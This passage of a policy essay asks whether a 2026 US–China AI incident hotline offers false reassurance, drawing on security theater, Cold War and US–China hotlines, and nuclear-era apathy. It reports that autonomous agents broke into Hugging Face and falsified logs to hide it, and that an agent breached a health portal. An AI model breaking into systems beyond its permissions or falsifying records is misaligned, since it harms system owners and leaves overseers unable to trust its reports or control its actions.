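The rest of the summit seems at first to fit Edelman's theory. Exporters on both sides got a framework for lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. American coal producers got a Chinese plan to import at least 10 million tonnes in each of 2027 and 2028. These organised interests received benefits with numbers and dates, while the general public's benefit, protection from AI incidents, had neither.

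But trade negotiators have decades of practice at writing down quantities, and there is no agreed way yet to count AI incidents. Nor did every organised interest benefit from the relationship. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, against the interests of the American companies that sell them. Edelman's argument better fits the fact that nothing announced with the channel imposed a burden on AI developers.

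### The channel against the five checks

Neither government has published a trigger for using the incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

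Outside experts have offered definitions that would classify real cases differently. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would cover the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in probably would not meet that standard.

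The most detailed proposal is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They would limit the channel to discrete events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, which probably excludes the Hugging Face break-in too. They would also keep out attacks that one government clearly attributes to the other. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, counts deliberate attacks using AI among the possible incidents. Without a written rule, an official on duty in July would have had to choose between these views during the attack.

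It is only partly clear who is responsible for the channel. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue opens") reported that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first round of talks in September. Those talks took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). But neither government has said which office would answer the line outside working hours.

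In one possible arrangement that Elmgren and Koh describe, the State Department would lead on the American side because it already runs a centre that exchanges nuclear notifications. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The choice matters because the two countries sent mismatched delegations to their previous attempt, a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the new talks avoid this mismatch.

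The channel puts no duty on developers. Triolo thinks both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting systems are underdeveloped in both countries but would start anyway, because AI is advancing quickly and a channel takes time to build. They also recommend that it stay voluntary for the two governments. Their position is reasonable, since an imperfect channel may still help when a government knows what has gone wrong. But it could go unused during an incident because nobody had told the officials who run it.

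OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the July break-in to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A duty to report within 24 hours of that finding would not have applied until nine days after the attack began.

Neither government has announced funding or staff for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The missing budget is weaker evidence that the channel is symbolic than it would be for a regulator, because the channel would cost little. Elmgren and Koh count it among the lowest-cost instruments either government has, and Triolo asks only for some dedicated technical staff. The lack of announced staff matters more, because whoever receives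 an alert has to know what stolen model weights are.

There is no public record of anyone using the channel, for an incident or a drill. Officials may have used it without saying so. They may also have agreed on triggers and contact points in private, as military officials often do. Private rules would protect people as well as public ones, but outsiders could not tell whether they existed.

Clarke's term "fantasy document" does not quite fit the channel. It describes a promise to manage a disaster, and the two governments have promised only to talk during one, which they can do. The term would fit if officials cited the channel as an answer to an AI system that nobody could control, because a prompt warning is of little use to a government that can do nothing about it.

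### What November added

On 10 November, Bessent gave a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reported that he expected the two sides to use their dialogue to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and to discuss keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology". He confirmed that they had agreed on a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents, but did not define a serious incident. He also warned that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

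Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI and a promise to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It reported no major breakthrough, and the United States had not yet published its own account.

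Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed at the meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA noted that no written statement issued after the talks mentioned this. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding would fail all five checks more clearly than the incident channel does, yet it sounds much more reassuring.

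UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. A search found no published confirmation that it took place and no account of what happened there.

American officials have not oversold the channel. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that wanted to calm the public with a symbol would normally claim more for it. Anyone who heard these remarks would have little reason to think that the channel took care of AI risk in general, though people who saw only a headline about an "AI safety channel" might well think so.

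### The White House Accord

Four days after announcing the channel, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is closer to ordinary corporate governance than to an emergency institution, but the same five checks apply.

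The accord sets out duties more specifically than the channel does, since a journalist can ask a company whether it has appointed an auditor. Within a week, the accord also had someone more or less responsible for it. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, October 2026) reported that Jay Clayton would head a new "Super Intelligence Force". But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it depends on developers choosing to comply, and a company that dropped its auditor would break no law. The first good evidence that the accord has substance would be a published audit that criticised the company paying for it.

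Edelman would have asked what the companies got in return. The obvious answer, a way to avoid binding rules, does not fit all of them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) that OpenAI, one of the signatories, had publicly called for binding regulation on 9 September, less than three weeks before the ceremony. OpenAI may have wanted national rules that suited it, for instance to replace stricter state laws, but a company trying to keep the public quiet would have had little reason to call for binding rules.

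### Have demands quietened?

If Edelman's theory applies to the channel, people who wanted protection from AI should have asked for it less after 25 September. An ideal test would compare polls that put the same question to similar samples in, say, August and November, and the number of bills introduced in each period. A search found neither. The only evidence found was a handful of public statements, which show little sign that people were asking for less protection.

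The announcement followed loud demands. OpenAI had called for regulation, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, asking for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of development.

Loud demands also came after the announcement. On 22 November, 58 days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. VOA quotes him rejecting a "handover" of society to AI and asking researchers to leave what he called the default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared the essay and went further, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and saying this "can't wait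 until 2027".

Wang's concern is especially relevant because a handover of society to AI could happen slowly. It would then resemble the gradual disempowerment that critics fear emergency institutions will draw attention away from. Wang, the chief AI officer of one of the world's largest technology companies, raised this concern publicly two months after the best-publicised AI emergency measure so far.

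The episode is still weak evidence about Edelman's theory. He expected an unorganised public to go quiet, but Wang and Ansari don't represent that public because they follow AI closely and know how little a hotline does. If office workers had relaxed in October, the pair's statements wouldn't have shown it. VOA's report also gives no sign that either was responding to the channel, so their statements can't show that it provoked demands or that it calmed either of them.

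The period is also short, and it included the midterm elections on 3 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Members of Congress introduce and pass few bills while they are campaigning, so a shortage of AI legislation in October would mean little. After the elections, the Republicans also have a new reason to reconsider their positions, and the Democrats have a new chance to act on their own.

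AI incidents were raising concern at the same time. Reports on the Hugging Face attack appeared at the end of August, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If, to use invented numbers, these events raised support for strict rules by six points and the channel lowered it by two, polls would show a four-point rise, which could be misread as evidence that the channel had calmed nobody. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group of people who had heard about the incidents but not the channel.

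Some people have treated the dialogue as a reason to ask for more. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece published on 24 November 2026, Gilad Abiri built on the agreement to talk about risks by proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That is the opposite of quiescence, though it is one specialist writing in a Chinese business publication.

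### Whether substance comes later

Supporters of the channel have a good reply to most of the five checks' findings. Many useful agreements began as little more than a statement, and two months is early to judge an agreement.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the best-known example. Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, made promises about borders and human rights that no court could enforce, and Western critics dismissed the human rights promises as empty. Within a year Soviet dissidents had founded a group in Moscow to document violations, and later conferences gave Western governments regular occasions to raise them. The agreement gained substance because outsiders could quote its published promises and because its signatories had agreed to meet again. The two governments in the AI channel have also agreed to meet again, but without a published trigger,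 nobody outside them can point to a promise that either has broken.

Staff can also turn a symbolic policy into a real one. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a new budgeting method largely for show. The agency hired people who could operate the method. They believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it in earnest. If the same thing happened with AI, a few technically trained officials on each side of the channel might matter more than another summit.

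US–China relations offer examples on both sides. Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade in May 2026, and it first met, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two navies talk regularly under their military maritime agreement about how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported a working group meeting in Hawaii in May and further talks in Shanghai in November, during a year of severe disputes over chips.

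After the earlier AI dialogue in Geneva, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in late 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached at the time of writing. The dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) notes that more than two years passed after Geneva without another official dialogue.

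It is easy to find symbolic agreements that gained substance but hard to say how often this happens, because the agreements that mattered are better remembered. People remember Helsinki, for example, but almost nobody outside the field remembers Geneva. Without a count of the agreements that faded away, any claim that symbolic agreements often gain substance is a guess.

Supporters could make the reply testable by saying what they expect to happen and by when. Godek and Elmgren's proposal for a standing dialogue lists four jobs that outsiders could look for: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. The Board of Trade first met about six months after its charter. At that pace, the AI channel should have named contact points and held some kind of exercise by the end of March 2027. If the two governments have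 only repeated the September sentence by then, the reply will look much weaker.

The best evidence that the channel is more than symbolic would be a notification that embarrassed the government sending it, such as an American warning, sent before Chinese officials had noticed, that a US company's model had broken into Chinese systems. Triolo doubts that the channel can last unless both sides protect the sensitive information in such messages. It would also have to survive the next dispute over chips or Taiwan and, by January 2029, another change of president, which the Geneva dialogue did not survive.

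Progress of this kind would answer the charge that the channel is symbolic, but it could worsen false reassurance about slow harms. A line with trained staff, regular drills and a few known successes would, unlike the present one, deserve public confidence. It would also be easier to mistake for protection against AI risk in general. Elmgren and Koh, whose plan would do most to give the channel substance, exclude "slow-onset problems" from its scope. They mean faults such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, which they think call for sustained work instead of an emergency response. Falling wages would be excluded for the same reason.

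## Security theater and the record of crisis hotlines

The US–China incident channel is too new to show whether a hotline makes people feel safer than they are. Airport checkpoints, police patrols and military hotlines have much longer records, but none of that evidence concerns AI, so it can only suggest how people might react to an AI emergency institution.

### Feeling safe and being safe

The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater". His *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defines it as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His later definition, quoted in Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009), covers measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. His example is the photo ID check in office buildings, where a uniformed guard gives the appearance of protection although nobody has explained how the check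 protects anyone.

The earlier definition is about purpose, and the later one is about effect. A government that sincerely set up a useless AI crisis unit would be engaging in security theater only under the later one. The false reassurance argument doesn't depend on anybody's motives, so the effect is what matters here.

Because people can be wrong about their own safety in either direction, felt and actual security combine in four ways:

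| | Actually secure | Actually insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Feel secure** | A household whose burglar alarm works | Airline passengers who trust a checkpoint that misses weapons |
| **Feel insecure** | New mothers who fear that a stranger will abduct their baby from hospital | Americans during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 |

Schneier (2008) argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people usually avoid feeling safer than they are because they notice results, provided they have enough good and bad examples to judge by and strong emotion doesn't distort their judgment. If a salesman exaggerates what a burglar alarm can do, crime figures will soon show that he was wrong. But if a government buys an antiterrorism system and there are no attacks before or after, nobody can tell whether it works.

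An AI hotline is more like the antiterrorism system than a crisis hotline, because the events it exists for are rare. For slow harms such as lower wages, figures come out regularly, but wages also depend on trade, interest rates and much else, so a worker can't easily tell from them whether anyone is protecting her from AI.

### When theater does some good

Schneier used to attack security theater as a waste. He softened his view after visiting friends in a maternity ward, where every newborn wore an electronic ankle bracelet that set off an alarm at the door. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000, while one in 145 died in infancy. Schneier concluded that the bracelets were mainly there to calm mothers, and that this was worthwhile because their fear was much greater than the danger.

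He makes the same case for tamper-resistant packaging, which spread after some well-publicised poisonings in the 1980s, although a poisoner with a syringe could still get through the seal. He also defends the National Guard troops posted in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases the theater brought an exaggerated fear closer to the real risk. But he thinks theater is usually not worth it, because it takes money and time and restricts freedom, and because politicians and companies can use it to avoid the hard work of making people safer.

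The concession could apply to some uses of AI. Suppose a patient refuses to let a hospital use an AI system that detects tumours more reliably than its doctors. A visible but medically pointless safeguard, such as a certificate on the wall, might persuade her to accept the better test.

Schneier's argument for security theater is much harder to apply to AI risk as a whole. He could calculate the risk of abduction from 233 cases among some 88 million births, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe or for the gradual loss of human influence. Before using theater to calm an overanxious public, an official would have to know how much anxiety the risk justifies.

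The danger may also change after security theater has reassured people. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) reports an objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks that if the real threat grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it. This matters more for AI, where new systems with new abilities appear every few months, than for abductions from maternity wards, which had become rarer. Reassurance that was about right when a government announced an institution could be badly out of date two years later.

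Schneier also points out that theater can protect the people who provide it. If a baby disappears, a hospital with bracelets can defend itself better to a jury than one that can only cite statistics. Governments have a similar incentive. After an AI disaster, a minister could point to the crisis body they had set up, whether or not it had helped.

### The airport tests of 2015

Airport screening is a rare case in which officials measured actual security. In 2015 auditors working for John Roth, inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, tried to take banned items through Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints. The Washington Times (2015) reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. The auditors were not specially trained infiltrators. Roth's account undercut the department's explanation for the failures, and the TSA's acting head lost his job.

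In September Roth's office completed its report on these tests, which the auditors had run at eight airports. The Washington Times (2015) quoted him as finding "layers of security simply missing" and reported that investigators blamed the technology, human error and the agency's own procedures. Roth testified to the Senate that the detailed results were classified as secret.

Seventy tests is a small sample, but if they were typical, the 67 failures make a true failure rate below about 88% unlikely. Even with poor detection, the checkpoints may have provided real security by deterring attackers who believed in them. They may also have made passengers safer by reassuring them, since people who are afraid of flying may drive instead, which is more dangerous. The tests did not measure how safe passengers felt, so they establish only half of what security theater requires.

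The difference between what officials and passengers knew is more relevant to AI. Roth told a House subcommittee that the failures had surprised neither his office nor the TSA, because the agency's own covert tests had shown similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Officials therefore had good reason to doubt the checkpoints, while passengers, who could not see the results, had much less. Keeping such results secret is reasonable because attackers would use them, but it also stops the public from noticing that its confidence is misplaced.

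The failures became public because the department had an independent inspector who looked for them. Roth (2016) told Congress in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* that the inspector's office carried out eight covert testing audits between 2004 and 2016. An AI hotline could have a similar check, such as an outside examiner who sends a mock alert at 3 a.m. and publishes how long the reply took.

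### Police on a quiet street

Critics of emergency institutions assume that visible protection reassures people. Experiments on police patrols show that it sometimes does the opposite.

In a study published in 2012, the social psychologist Evelien van de Veer and her colleagues asked shoppers in Amsterdam how safe they felt at that moment. Some shoppers could see two to four police officers on patrol and others could not. Seeing the police made no difference overall, and men who could see them felt less safe. Jarrett (2013) explains in *It's not just criminals who feel unsafe when the police are around* that most surveys had instead asked people whether they thought more police would make them feel safer.

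The researchers then showed 124 students photographs of street scenes, some edited to include a police officer. The officer made an alley covered in graffiti look safer and a leafy residential street look less safe. The effect appeared in both sexes but was stronger in men.

Van de Veer argues in Resource's *Blue uniforms not reassuring everywhere* that people who see police assume something is going on. Where they already expect crime, they take the officer as a sign that help is near. The 209 passers-by in the first study were in three fairly safe neighbourhoods, which would explain why the police did not reassure them.

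The result for men on the street is weaker than the one for photographs, because the researchers found it in one subgroup after finding no effect overall. Sayer (2018), in *Police patrols and feelings of safety*, cites earlier work suggesting that extra patrols can backfire where people already think crime is high, the opposite of what van de Veer found in the alley. In an online study of 158 people, Oltvoort (2017), in *De effecten van beveiligingscamera's op veiligheidsgevoelens* (the effects of security cameras on feelings of safety), found that respondents mostly rated a place without a camera as safest and a place with a camera and a police sign as least safe. This was a student thesis, so it deserves little weight by itself.

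Brands, van Aalst and Schwanen (2015), in *Safety, surveillance and policing in the night-time economy*, found that people in nightlife areas more often saw police officers as friendly and reassuring, and were more divided about door staff. Surveillance and policing made a minority feel less safe at night. Together, these studies give no reliable rule for when protection reassures people, but they show that it does not always do so.

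If van de Veer's pattern held for AI, the effect of an emergency institution would depend on how worried people already were. Someone who had never worried about AI might take a new crisis body as a warning, while someone who was already afraid might relax. This would complicate the arguments of both the critics and their opponents, because the people most likely to relax would be those with the strongest reasons to demand protection. But a momentary feeling of safety on a street is very different from a decision about whether to support a law, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on AI hotlines.

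### Washington and Moscow, 1963

Military hotlines are the closest precedent for an AI hotline. The idea of a direct line between Washington and Moscow slightly predates the Cuban Missile Crisis, which made it urgent. IEEE-USA InSight traces early suggestions to *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel by Peter George in which a misunderstanding between the two capitals leads to nuclear war.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments found their ordinary channels too slow. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that a messenger collected the embassy's telegrams and that the staff could only pray he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

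American and Soviet negotiators signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Each government took responsibility for keeping the hotline working on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, an annex settled the route, the costs and the exchange of equipment.

The line carried only text, despite the later legend of a red telephone. Messages typed on teleprinters travelled through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki on a 10,000-mile cable, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013), and there was also a radio circuit. The legend shows, in a small way, that an institution can be famous without being understood, though the mistake did no harm here.

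Washington sent the first test message over the Washington–Moscow hotline on 30 August 1963. It was the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the ten digits. Operators then tested the line every day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The United States first used it for something other than a test when Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy that November.

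Washington and Moscow next used the hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when they needed to be clear about what American warships in the region were doing. In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, Simon and Simon (2017) argue that Soviet leaders used the line much more broadly than the two governments had intended in 1963. The Associated Press reported on the hotline's fiftieth anniversary that leaders had also used it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. By that anniversary, it could carry telephone calls and email.

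The 1963 hotline agreement reserved the line for emergencies but did not list the events that justified a message. The line worked well enough without a written trigger, which the AI incident channel also lacks. But the hotline had clear responsibilities, dedicated equipment and daily tests. Leaders in 1967 also knew that there was a war on, while OpenAI needed more than a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A vague trigger is a bigger handicap when people can't easily recognise the emergency.

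It is hard to say how much the hotline contributed to peace. As Ruhl points out, governments classify most crisis messages, and nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone without the line. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises", but he was responsible for part of the system.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States hoped for something similar with China. The two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998 and agreed on a defence telephone link between their armed forces in February 2008, adding video in 2015. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, reviewed what happened when American officials tried to get through during a crisis:

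| Year | Crisis | Response from the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The US accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US Navy aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
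| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart and reassured him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | The US defence secretary and General Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused the US defence secretary's call |

The table makes the hotlines look slightly worse than the evidence supports. The 2001 call came from an ambassador, and the 2016 messages went by ship's radio, so neither tested a hotline. Only the 2020 success and the 2023 refusal clearly involved the defence telephone link. Successful calls are also less likely than refused ones to become public, so nobody can calculate a success rate from this list. Still, the Chinese side tended not to answer when relations were at their worst, which is when leaders most need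 a hotline.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons why Chinese officials don't answer hotline calls promptly, none of which is faulty equipment. Chinese leaders think that hotlines make American forces bolder near China's coast, much as seatbelts might encourage speeding. Chinese strategists also treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste. Junior officials have little authority to talk to foreigners and could be accused of being under foreign influence if they tried. Nobody replies until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days.

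If the same habits carry over to AI, an American warning about a runaway system could wait for days while officials in Beijing settled on a reply. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's proposal for a text line on which an official can confirm that a message has arrived without answering it. Such a line would be easier to accept in a system where nobody wants to speak first, and it would at least tell the sender that somebody had read the warning.

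China suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays South China Morning Post reporting. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contact through it remained limited.

A joint U.S.-China working group on crisis communication, set up in 2020, met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. A Pentagon director responsible for China and a Chinese senior colonel led the delegations. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) relayed the American statement, which describes the meeting as annual. China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). If both descriptions are right, the group has met four times when it should have met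 six or seven. UA.News mistakenly called it the group's first meeting.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the armed forces had also promised in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By 16 November they were still negotiating. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of another South China Morning Post report, attributed the delay to a disagreement between the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department over the memorandum's scope. China, which had proposed it, was keen to sign. So American hesitation can hold up crisis communication too, even though a Department of War official said in 2026 that Washington wanted these contacts to last whatever happened in the wider relationship.

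This record is relevant to false reassurance among officials. Freeman and McFarland warn American policymakers not to treat China's willingness to negotiate hotlines as a sign it will use them, and they suspect that the success of the Soviet line raised expectations too high. They don't show that anyone in Washington neglected another precaution as a result. The refused calls have also been widely reported, and on Schneier's account such bad examples bring feelings of security back towards the facts. Officials have no such examples from an AI channel that nobody has used.

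### American apathy about nuclear weapons

The critics' best historical case is the change in American opinion after 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline that year, and on 24 September the Senate approved a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Public concern then collapsed while the arsenals kept growing.

In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes how Americans went from being very frightened of nuclear war to paying it little attention. Radioactive material from nuclear tests had turned up in wheat and milk, schools held air-raid drills, and thousands of people attended a rally in New York in 1960 to call for an end to the arms race. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and soon afterwards the subject disappeared from the list. The Student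 Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

The danger had not shrunk in proportion. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the later tests were underground. Both superpowers built more powerful missiles, and some American missiles could carry up to 16 warheads, each aimed at a different target.

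Boyer considers two common explanations and finds them insufficient. One is that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to think about, an idea he takes from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. The other is the influence of the armed forces and weapons manufacturers. He objects that both were present throughout the period, so neither can explain why concern rose and then fell. He offers five explanations of his own:

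- People thought the risk had diminished, because a series of treaties gave an appearance of progress.
- The threat lost its immediacy once tests went underground, memories of Hiroshima faded and film-makers turned to other subjects.
- Enthusiasm for nuclear power, which officials promised would bring cheap energy and medical wonders, offset the fear of nuclear weapons.
- Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, and the theory of deterrence suggested that weapons on both sides would keep the peace.
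- The Vietnam War absorbed the energy of activists, and the radical students of the 1960s rejected the older anti-nuclear groups.

The perception of diminished risk is closest to the false reassurance argument. Boyer quotes an editor who thought in 1975 that the "elaborate staging" of arms control talks had probably persuaded many people that the threat was shrinking. Boyer grants that these people were partly right, because war between the superpowers became less likely after 1963 even as the weapons multiplied.

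His most specific evidence comes from Students for a Democratic Society, a radical campus organisation. Its 1963 manifesto pointed to the test ban and "other first-step efforts", and concluded that the government understood the need to avoid nuclear war. These activists took a limited agreement as a sign that somebody competent was managing the larger danger, and put their effort into poverty, civil rights and American intervention abroad instead. Critics expect people to draw nearly the same inference from an AI hotline. But the manifesto also reflected a general belief that the country's managers were rational, and the group had other reasons to change its focus.

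### How much of this was the hotline?

Boyer's article never mentions the hotline, so the best historical case for complacency rests on other causes. The omission doesn't prove that the hotline had no effect.

The hotline's effect on public fear is almost impossible to separate from the test ban treaty's, because the two came so close together. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and newspapers announced the test ban on 26 July, so the public knew of the hotline but not the treaty for only about five weeks. By the time the line was working, at the end of August, the treaty was front-page news. Polls on nuclear fear from early June and mid-July 1963 would be the best evidence, but Boyer's figures are from 1959 and 1965.

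Vietnam is easier to separate, at least in part, because anti-nuclear groups were already collapsing in 1964 and the major escalation came in February 1965. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributed the change of mood to the end of the Cuban crisis, the test ban and vague signs of better relations with Moscow. The hotline might be one of those signs, but he did not name it.

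Britain's anti-nuclear movement also faded in the mid-1960s, although the hotline did not connect London to Moscow. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the international decline partly to exhausted activists and partly to a belief that the test ban and better relations between the superpowers had ended the crisis. The British could have taken comfort from other countries' hotline, but the test ban, which their own government had signed, seems a likelier reason for the decline.

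Anti-nuclear activism revived in the late 1970s and grew rapidly in the early 1980s, while the hotline was still in operation. Boyer objected to the theory of numbing because something that stays the same can't explain why concern fell and then rose again. The same objection applies to the claim that the hotline made people complacent. A new institution might reassure people only when they first hear of it, but that would be a much milder effect than a lasting loss of attention.

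How much Americans' feelings changed is also disputed. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies carried out since 1945 and concluded in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) that ordinary people's beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in four decades. They thought it fairly unlikely, expected to die if it happened, seldom worried about it and took almost no action.

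The two accounts are partly compatible. Boyer's 64% and 16% come from asking about the country's most urgent problem, and people who fear nuclear war as much as ever will stop naming it once another problem seems more pressing. Activists were always a small minority, so their movement could collapse without much change in what most people believed. But several of Fiske's comparisons are between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, both periods of high concern, and could miss a dip in between. If she is right about the public, the collapse Boyer describes was mainly a loss of attention and organised pressure, and false beliefs may have had little to do with it.

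The test ban may hold a more useful lesson for AI than the hotline does. It removed the part of the danger that people could detect, the fallout in their milk, but left the weapons. Concern could then fade without anyone believing anything false, because the reminders were gone. By quickly containing the most visible incidents, an effective AI crisis body could likewise reduce concern about slow harms.

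## Risk compensation, moral hazard and back-up plans

Protection can change what people do as well as how worried they are. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a homeowner with fire insurance may put off repairing the wiring. If AI emergency institutions have a similar effect, governments and AI companies could take bigger risks because somebody is standing by to deal with the consequences. The evidence comes from other fields: car safety rules, helmets and masks, flood defences, and plans to cool the planet artificially.

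### Using up safety and passing on losses

Risk compensation means that people take more risk because they feel better protected. In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund described the theory as holding that people "use up" the additional safety by acting more riskily.

Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means taking less care because someone or something else will bear the loss. Vrolix (2006) explains in a research review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, that an insurer can't see how carefully its customers drive, so a customer can save effort at the insurer's expense.

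Some writers use "risk compensation" and "moral hazard" as synonyms, but the mechanisms differ. Better brakes make a crash less likely, while insurance leaves the chance of a crash unchanged and makes someone else pay for it. An AI developer is engaging in risk compensation if it releases a model early because a government team could limit the damage to its own business. It is moral hazard if the developer releases the model early because taxpayers would pay for the clean-up.

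Risk compensation and moral hazard can occur without any false belief. A driver may know exactly how good the new brakes are and drive faster to arrive sooner. Both mechanisms also usually involve only the danger that the protection reduces, whereas critics of AI emergency institutions are worried about slow harms that a hotline doesn't address. Even strong evidence of risk compensation would therefore support only part of their argument.

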